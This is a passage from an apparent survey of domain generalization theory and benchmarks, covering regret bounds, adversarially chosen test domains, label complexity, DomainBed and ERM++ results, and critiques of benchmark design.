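Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, start from the mixture assumption, which they call interpolation. Since the worst mixture is always a single training domain, allowing every mixture gives the learner the same problem as allowing only the training domains. The same is true of a popular model of extrapolation, due to Krueger and colleagues, that lets weights go slightly below zero. If the weights sum to 1 and none is below −κ, the worst case for f is

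$$\max_i\Big[(1+N\kappa)\,R_{P_i}(f)-\kappa\sum_{j}R_{P_j}(f)\Big].$$

In the example with 10% and 30% children, the distribution at the clinic with 40% is 1.5 times the second clinic's minus 0.5 times the first's, so it is allowed if κ = 0.5. A rule with 4% error at the first clinic and 8% at the second has 1.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 10% error at the third. This extrapolation is exact because the clinics differ only in their proportion of children. Other combinations can have negative probabilities, and then no real domain corresponds to them.

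In both models the opponent still picks from a short list. Rosenfeld and colleagues find this unsatisfying because they expect extrapolation to be harder. They propose a game with many rounds. In round t, the learner commits to a predictor f_t, and an opponent then picks a mixture of a fixed set of domains. The learner incurs the risk of f_t on that mixture, sees the mixture, and may update its predictor. Its *regret* after T rounds is its total risk minus the total risk of the best single predictor in hindsight.

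A small example shows why refitting to all past domains works in this game. Let the predictor be one number f between 0 and 1, and let the opponent choose a number z_t in the same range, with loss (f_t − z_t)². The learner plays the average of all earlier z's, which is what pooled ERM returns. Including z_t raises the total loss of the best fixed number by exactly (1 − 1/t)(f_t − z_t)². The learner's regret therefore grows by (f_t − z_t)²/t in that round, so after T rounds it is at most 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/T. The average regret per round is at most about 0.18 after 20 rounds and 0.05 after 100, whatever the opponent does.

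Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that ERM, or a noisy version of it, has the best possible worst-case regret for both interpolation and extrapolation when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Extrapolation needs about as many domains as interpolation but is much harder to compute, and doing well over all the extrapolated combinations is NP-hard. This is partly because 1.5 times one convex function minus 0.5 times another need not be convex, so the learner may have to minimize a function with many local minima.

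The game needs no μ, but its guarantee differs from those of the earlier theorems. The learner sees each test domain after predicting on it, which a deployed classifier often can't do. The regret bound also doesn't limit the error on any particular domain. After 100 rounds with z = 0, the opponent can play z = 1, and the learner's loss in that round is 1. If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, the best fixed predictor has a loss of ¼ in every round, so low regret only guarantees an average loss not much above ¼.

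### Domains chosen by an adversary

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu drop every assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. They are motivated by medicine, where well-funded research hospitals collect most of the data. A diagnostic tool that works in one of these hospitals can do worse in another, and a rural population may have no data at all. The opposite-label argument rules out an absolute guarantee for that population, so they seek the best guarantee that the evidence can support.

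They assume only that some predictor f\* in F has an error of at most a on every training domain. It may do badly on the test domain. Take a threshold b above a. Each training domain rules out the predictors whose error on it exceeds b, and the survivors form the benchmark set

$$B=\{f\in F:\;R_{P_i}(f)\le b\text{ for every }i\}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's predictor must satisfy, for every possible test domain T,

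$$R_T(\hat f)\le\max_{f\in B}R_T(f)+\varepsilon.$$

Competing with the worst survivor is a reasonable goal if a = b, because even exact knowledge of the training domains would show only that f\* is one of the survivors, and would give no reason to prefer one over another.

In the example of patients A and B from the section on most domains, with b = 0.25, cut-offs 1 and 2 both survive training on patient A alone. Their errors on patient B are 0.2 and 0.4, so the guarantee for B is 0.4. Once B is also a training patient, only cut-off 1 survives, and the guarantee for any later patient is the error of that cut-off. Training on a second patient exactly like A would not have ruled out any more cut-offs. On a mirror-image patient, every surviving cut-off does badly, so the guarantee is necessarily vacuous.

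An unlabelled sample from T can show how often the survivors disagree there. If no two survivors disagree on more than a fraction q of the inputs from T, a learner that returns a survivor has error at most R_T(f\*) + q on T. Cut-offs 1 and 2, for example, disagree on 20% of B's cells. The sample can't show whether f\* itself has low error on T.

### How many labels the strict and relaxed goals need

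Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled examples needed in the worst case over classes of VC dimension V is

$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2}\;N\left(V+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

This holds for thresholds and ε below ¼ and V at least 10 ln N.

The lower bound uses inputs that are long strings of bits, and F contains one predictor for each bit, which returns that bit as the label. One special bit is wrong with probability a in every training domain. The others fall into N blocks, and block i is slightly worse than b in domain i only. For a = 5% and b = 10%, with three domains, the construction gives these error rates:

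| Training domain | Special bit | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 12.5% |

In the test domain the bits are random and the label equals the special bit, so every other bit is wrong half the time and the learner has to find the special one. Only data from domain 1 can rule out block 1, only data from domain 2 can rule out block 2, and so on. The learner therefore needs N times as many samples as it would need to rule out one block.

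Finding a predictor that only needs low error on all N training domains takes far fewer examples, of order V + N instead of VN. In the construction, a majority vote over many bits would have low error on those domains because the bits' errors are independent, but it would be wrong almost half the time in the test domain. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu show that the V + N rate does apply when b is more than 2a and F already contains all majority votes of its members.

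If the benchmark also allows predictors that exceed b on up to a fraction γ of the training domains, the factor N falls to 1/γ for γ between 1/N and ¼. The table compares the two formulas for a = 5%, b = 10%, V = 100 and δ = 0.05, with constants and logarithms set to one.

| Training domains N | Strict benchmark | Relaxed benchmark, γ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82,000 labels | 41,000 labels |
| 100 | 410,000 | 41,000 |
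| 1,000 | 4.1 million | 41,000 |

One of the two learners behind the relaxed bound repeatedly picks a training domain at random and draws a small batch of examples from it. A predictor fails on a batch if its error there is above (a + b)/2, and the learner returns the predictor with the fewest failures. The predictor f\* rarely fails. A predictor outside the relaxed benchmark has error above b on more than a fraction γ of the domains, so it fails noticeably more often. The number of batches needed to distinguish f\* from such a predictor depends on γ but not on N, so the learner may never sample from some domains.

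The relaxed guarantee is weaker because the worst member of a larger benchmark can be worse. Relaxing the guarantee makes sense if the odd training domains are anomalies, such as a laboratory that reversed its labels, but not if the test domain resembles them. For example, if one of twenty hospitals is rural and γ is 10%, a predictor that fails only at the rural hospital stays in the benchmark, so the guarantee for a new rural hospital loses the most relevant evidence.

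### A few labels from the test domain

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also let the learner see m labelled examples from the test domain first. In the worst case, this doesn't reduce the data it needs from the training domains until m is of order

$$\frac{V+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and at that point the test domain's labels are enough on their own. With V = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 labels. In their construction, the label in the test domain follows the special bit only slightly more often than chance, so each example gives little information about which bit is special. If the survivors make no errors on the test domain, the threshold is lower, with ε in place of ε², or about 1,000 labels.

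This result concerns how much training data is needed to match the worst survivor. A few labels can still help choose among the survivors. Cut-offs 1 and 2 differ only on patient B's cells with a reading of 1, which make up 20% of the total, and one such labelled cell decides between them. Fourteen random labelled cells include at least one such cell with probability 96%.

### The same benchmark under μ

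When the training domains are independent draws from μ, the comparison with the worst survivor turns into a number. With probability at least 1 − δ over the domains, every f in the relaxed benchmark satisfies

$$\Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)>b+\eta\big]\le\gamma+C\left(\sqrt{\gamma A}+A\right),\qquad A=\frac{d\ln^2(2N)+\ln(2/\delta)}{N},$$

where η > 0 is a margin, d is the domain shattering dimension at threshold b + η with gap η/2, and C is an unspecified constant. With γ = 0, this has the same form as the bound of Dwork and colleagues for the min-max learner.

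With γ, a and b fixed, the relaxed route needs on the order of V labels in total, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of N, while the min-max analysis uses on the order of V labels from each training domain, or NV in total. The number of training domains still has to grow with d. For d = 4, γ = 5%, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, 10,000 training domains limit the share of bad new domains to about 13%, and the bound can't fall below γ however many domains are added.

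For each member of the benchmark, the theorem limits the share of new domains on which that member fails. Different members may fail on different domains, so there may be many new domains on which at least one member fails. This doesn't matter for a learner that returns a single member.

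## Do the bounds agree with results on benchmarks?

The bound for pooled ERM covers any method that picks from the same class of predictors, so it gives no reason to expect a specialized method to do better. The largest controlled comparison found that specialized methods do no better than pooled ERM, but the comparison used too few training domains for the bound to explain the result.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran this comparison for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* because earlier results were hard to compare across papers, which had used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures. Their test suite, DomainBed, tests nine methods on seven image datasets using the same procedure. The methods are pooled ERM and eight others, including IRM, several that match feature distributions across domains (such as CORAL and MMD), and Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different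 domains.

1. Hide one domain for testing and train on the others.
2. Train 20 networks with random settings for learning rate, batch size and so on.
3. Pick one of the 20 by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy on the hidden domain.
4. Repeat for every domain, and run the whole study three times with new random choices.

This required training 45,900 networks. The rule in step 3 matters because nobody has labelled data from the test domain in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules. The first scores networks on held-out images from the training domains. The second, leave-one-domain-out validation, holds out each training domain in turn. They note that this rule assumes a meta-distribution. The third, an "oracle" rule, scores networks on the test domain itself. They include it for reference but don't accept it as a valid method. The table gives average accuracy over the seven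 datasets and accuracy on Colored MNIST alone.

| Rule for choosing settings | Pooled ERM | Best of the other eight | Pooled ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Held-out domains | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat pooled ERM by more than one point under any rule. Pooled ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and they don't rule out that other methods would gain from the same changes.

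Most of the differences between the rules come from Colored MNIST. Choosing settings on held-out domains lowers pooled ERM's accuracy by 3.2 points on average, and Colored MNIST accounts for 2.5 of them. This is probably because Colored MNIST has only three domains, one with the colours reversed. When the reversed domain is one of the two training domains, each validation network trains on one domain and is scored on the other, where colour usually predicts the wrong label. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% there, higher than one that has learned to use colour, so the rule tends to select bad settings.

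IRM's advantage under the oracle rule is also confined to this dataset. On the other six, it averages 69.0% and pooled ERM averages 70.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in those six the domain changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. With a flexible enough class, IRM and pooled ERM then have the same target, so the number of domains isn't needed to explain their similar averages. *OoD Bench* (2022) sorted benchmarks into two groups by the kind of shift that dominates, and found that methods have strengths on one kind and limitations on the other, a difference that an average over all seven datasets hides.

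### Stronger baselines and larger pretraining

Later work mostly improved the ERM baseline. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) kept the pooled objective and tuned parts of training that DomainBed had left fixed. It trains until accuracy on held-out validation images stops improving, then retrains on all the data, including those images. It also starts from better pretrained weights and averages the network's weights over the course of training. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, still found no clear evidence that specialized methods outperform ERM across the standard benchmarks.

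On the five DomainBed datasets other than the two MNIST variants, ERM++ raised accuracy from 64.2% to 68.9% with the same size of network (ResNet-50). The best combination of specialized methods built on the older baseline reached 68.1%. Adding one of them, MIRO, to ERM++ gave 69.4%, so specialized methods can still help, but the gain is 0.5 points, down from nearly 2.

Removing weight averaging hurt accuracy most, lowering it to 65.9%. Averaging keeps the final network closer to its pretrained starting point, which fits the bound, since the bound implies that complexity should be limited. Teterwak and colleagues instead propose that the pretraining images may resemble the test domain more than the training domains do, so a network that moves too far from its starting point loses useful features.

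Their results with a larger network, a vision transformer (ViT-B), support that explanation. The same recipe gave very different accuracies depending on the pretraining data:

| Pretrained weights (ViT-B) | Images used in pretraining | Average accuracy after ERM++ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.4 million | 65.3% |
| ImageNet-22k | 14 million | 67.5% |
| CLIP | 400 million, with captions | 76.9% |
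| DINOv2 | 142 million | 78.6% |

Changing the starting weights changed accuracy by 13 points, compared with a difference of about one point between the top methods in DomainBed. CLIP can also label images without any training on the benchmark, by comparing each image with the names of the classes. It then reaches 96.1% accuracy on PACS and averages 68.3% over the five datasets, which is about the same average as ERM++ gets with a ResNet-50 trained on every domain but one. However, CLIP's accuracy is only 23.1% on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita.

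With pretraining on this scale, the hidden domain may not really be unseen. Teterwak and colleagues searched for copies of benchmark images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that they treat as representative of such pretraining data. They sampled 200 images per dataset and found near-exact copies of 9% of those from PACS, 8% from Office-Home and 7.5% from DomainNet. They found none for the other datasets, including two from WILDS, one of satellite images and one of tumour scans. CLIP without further training scored 19.7% on the satellite images and 55.3% on the tumour scans, while ERM++ starting from DINOv2 scored 54.8% and 95.9%, so good pretraining also helps on images that are scarce on the web.

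N = 3 therefore undercounts the domains that shaped the predictor. Li and colleagues note that a fixed network pretrained on independent data causes no difficulty, because the bound then applies to whatever the learner fits on top of it. But if the pretraining data contain the hidden domain, the score no longer measures error on a new domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends self-supervised pretraining (which uses no labels) or training from scratch, along with several test domains instead of one. Self-supervised pretraining would keep a network from learning the benchmark's labels in advance, but the pretraining data could still include the benchmark's images.

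### Regularization for seen and unseen domains

Li and colleagues tested their own bound by training a linear support vector machine on fixed features from a pretrained network (DINO), which let them control complexity through a single number, C. Training minimizes C times the average loss plus the squared size of the weights, so a small C means strong regularization. They tried values of C from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁰ on six datasets and compared two tasks. In the first, they trained the classifier on all domains and tested it on new images from those domains. In the second, they tested it on a domain left out of training.

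In both tasks, accuracy rose with C and then fell. On every dataset, the best C for an unseen domain was smaller than the best C for seen ones, as one would expect from the bound's extra complexity term. The best C for the worst hidden domain was close to the best C for the average, as predicted.

They then asked which validation rule finds a good C without looking at the test domain.

| Data (features from the larger DINO network) | C chosen on held-out domains | C chosen on held-out images | Ratio of the two values of C |
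|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 74.3% | 70.6% | 27 |
| VLCS | 80.4% | 80.5% | 1.2 |
| Office-Home | 73.6% | 73.1% | 3.4 |
| SVIRO | 97.2% | 95.3% | about 100 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4% | 38.8% | about 250 |

The last column shows how many times larger C typically was when chosen on held-out images rather than held-out domains. Choosing it on held-out domains gave better results in 8 of the 11 comparisons that Li and colleagues report, and was at most 0.2 points worse in the other three. They call this result decisive and attribute DomainBed's opposite finding to noisy tuning, because DomainBed tried only 20 random settings per network. That seems plausible, and Colored MNIST also explains part of the finding, since the gap for pooled ERM in DomainBed shrinks to 0.8 points without it.

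The ratios in the table are harder to reconcile with the bound. For a linear classifier, both complexity terms grow in proportion to the size of the weights, and the term for new domains is √n times as large as the one for new examples. PACS and VLCS each have four domains and about 2,500 images per domain, so on both datasets the bound penalizes large weights about 50 times as heavily for an unseen domain as for a seen one. C doesn't translate exactly into this penalty, but the bound doesn't explain why the ratio is 27 on PACS and only 1.2 on VLCS. The gap must come from how the domains differ, which the 2022 bound leaves out.

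To explain the erratic results in DomainBed, Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks with eight methods, using five random settings for each, and measured each network's complexity after training. As measured complexity grew, accuracy on unseen domains followed the usual pattern of underfitting and overfitting. Plain ERM, which they stopped at different points in training, covered a similar range of complexity and accuracy. These results suggest that methods differ partly in how strongly they regularize. The evidence is weaker than that from the linear experiment because many other things vary with complexity in a neural network.

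These experiments supported the bound's qualitative implications for regularization and validation. They didn't test how fast error falls with N, because Li and colleagues never varied N. Stronger regularization is also likely to help whenever the test domain differs from the training data, whether or not the training and test domains are drawn from the same μ.

### Four image styles are not a sample from μ

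With three training domains, the domain sampling term alone is 2.4, so the bound is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Even for a single predictor fixed in advance, the simpler bound allows a gap of 0.71 between its average error and its error on three domains. The results on PACS therefore can't confirm or contradict the theory's numbers.

The way benchmarks choose the test domain is a separate problem. Suppose μ produced the four image styles in PACS with equal probability. A new draw would then differ from all three training draws only 42% of the time, but the benchmark always tests on a style missing from training. If μ instead covered all possible styles and these four were a random sample from it, leave-one-out testing would be fair. But researchers picked the four for being different, so they are probably not a random sample. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly ask why a network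 trained on realistic images should be able to classify cartoons, and add that anyone who wanted a cartoon classifier would collect some labelled cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities as better tasks.

Four domains also give a poor estimate of average domain risk. Pooled ERM scored 88.1% on paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches. If these were independent draws, the standard error of their average would be about 4.6 points. DomainBed reports a standard error of 0.5 points, which measures how much the result varies across repeated experiments on the same four styles. That is the right measure for comparing methods on PACS, but it understates the uncertainty in predicting accuracy on a fifth style.

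### How error falls with the number of domains

A direct test of the theory would vary N and hold the total number of examples fixed. Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) did this on PACS in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*. For each hidden style, they trained on one, two and then three of the other styles, subsampling to keep the number of images the same. Accuracy on the hidden style rose as they added styles, even though training on some of these styles alone had given poor accuracy on the others.

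The direction of the results agrees with the bound, but each curve has only three points, too few to estimate a rate. They added the styles in just one random order for each hidden style, and the distance between the features of the training and test images fell each time. Because this distance fell as the number of domains N grew, the experiment can't separate the effect of N from the effect of distance, which they consider the full explanation.

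Which domains a learner adds can matter more than how many. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST in two ways, so N was the same in both. Accuracy on the worst domain stayed far below the median when colour agreed with the label in the added domain, but came much closer to the median when colour disagreed. Under μ, a learner can't choose its domains, and the bound averages over lucky and unlucky draws. A curve of error against N therefore needs many random subsets of domains at each N.

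The clearest curves of error against the number of training domains come from artificial domains. Wang, Wu and Zhang varied the number of domains in ColoredMNIST from 4 to 192, and the error fell at about the predicted rate from 20 domains up. The evidence from real data is weaker. In the Parkinson's recordings, pooled training had a lower error with 35 patients than with 10, but the number of recordings per patient also differed. Teterwak and colleagues compare networks on satellite images and tumour scans from WILDS, but they keep the training domains fixed, so each dataset gives only one point on the curve.

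The Amazon reviews that Zhu and colleagues used would allow a better test, since they have 1,252 reviewers for training and 1,334 others for testing. One could train on random subsets of 20, 80, 320 and 1,252 reviewers, with about 3,900 reviews in total each time. If the excess risk falls as 1/√N, it should halve at each step. If it falls faster, the reviewers are an easier case than the worst μ. The result would also be more precise than on PACS. If the reviewers are independent draws from μ, the average accuracy over the 1,334 test reviewers is within 4 points of the true average with 95% confidence, compared with 68 points for the four domains of PACS.

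### Can benchmarks separate invariant from pooled predictors?

Another criticism is that the shifts in these datasets probably don't make spurious features very harmful. On many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on new data from the training domains are also more accurate on the test domain, and plotting one accuracy against the other gives points close to a rising line. Researchers call this *accuracy on the line*. If spurious features did much harm, models that exploited them would gain accuracy on the training domains and lose it on the test domain, which would disrupt this pattern.

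Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks are at fault in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited show accuracy on the line. According to an earlier version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a dataset is a reliable test if the spurious correlation is reversed or much weaker in the test domain.

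In Colored MNIST, shape predicts the label better than colour in the test domain only if colour is right less than 75% of the time there. If colour were still right 80% of the time, a model that relies on colour, the spurious feature, would beat one that relies on shape in both training and testing.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes how a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest images learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model can score well on images from treated patients and miss the condition in people who haven't been treated yet. A benchmark in which nearly every positive case has a tube wouldn't reveal this failure.

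In PACS, every class appears in every style in similar proportions, so style is of little use for predicting the class. Sivaprasad and colleagues argue that learning features common to all styles is then the easiest solution for a network. They built a harder version by leaving a different style out of training for each class. For example, the training data might include sketches of dogs but show horses only in photographs, paintings and cartoons. The network can then learn that a sketch is not a horse. Networks did worse on this version even though they had seen every style in training, and a method that suppresses style-specific features improved on ERM by 8% on average. So pooled ERM can do worse than a specialized method when the training data contain a misleading shortcut.

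The usual reply is that if accuracy on the line holds on most datasets from real sources, then spurious correlations that reverse are rare in practice, and pooled ERM is the right choice. The theory under μ partly supports this reply, since a benchmark for average risk should favor predictors that use correlations that hold in nearly all domains.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can come from averaging over a mixed test set. Their method, OODSelect, searches the test data for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some with more than half of the test examples. A search like this will find some reversals by chance, since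 it can collect images that the better models happen to get wrong. The size of the subsets and their coherent content make chance a less likely explanation. The evidence would be stronger if new images of the same kind, collected afterwards, showed the same reversal.

Even a confirmed reversal doesn't contradict the bounds under μ, which limit the average error but allow high error on part of the data. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues objected in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) that standard evaluations don't reveal why methods do badly, and proposed splitting the error into components. Testing a guarantee on most new domains requires the share of test domains where the error is too high, which an average over four domains can't estimate.

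Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend building new tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to labels. These are good tests for invariance methods, but they would test the bounds only if the training data also included several such events. What we can learn about μ from the training domains doesn't cover an event that appears only in the test data.
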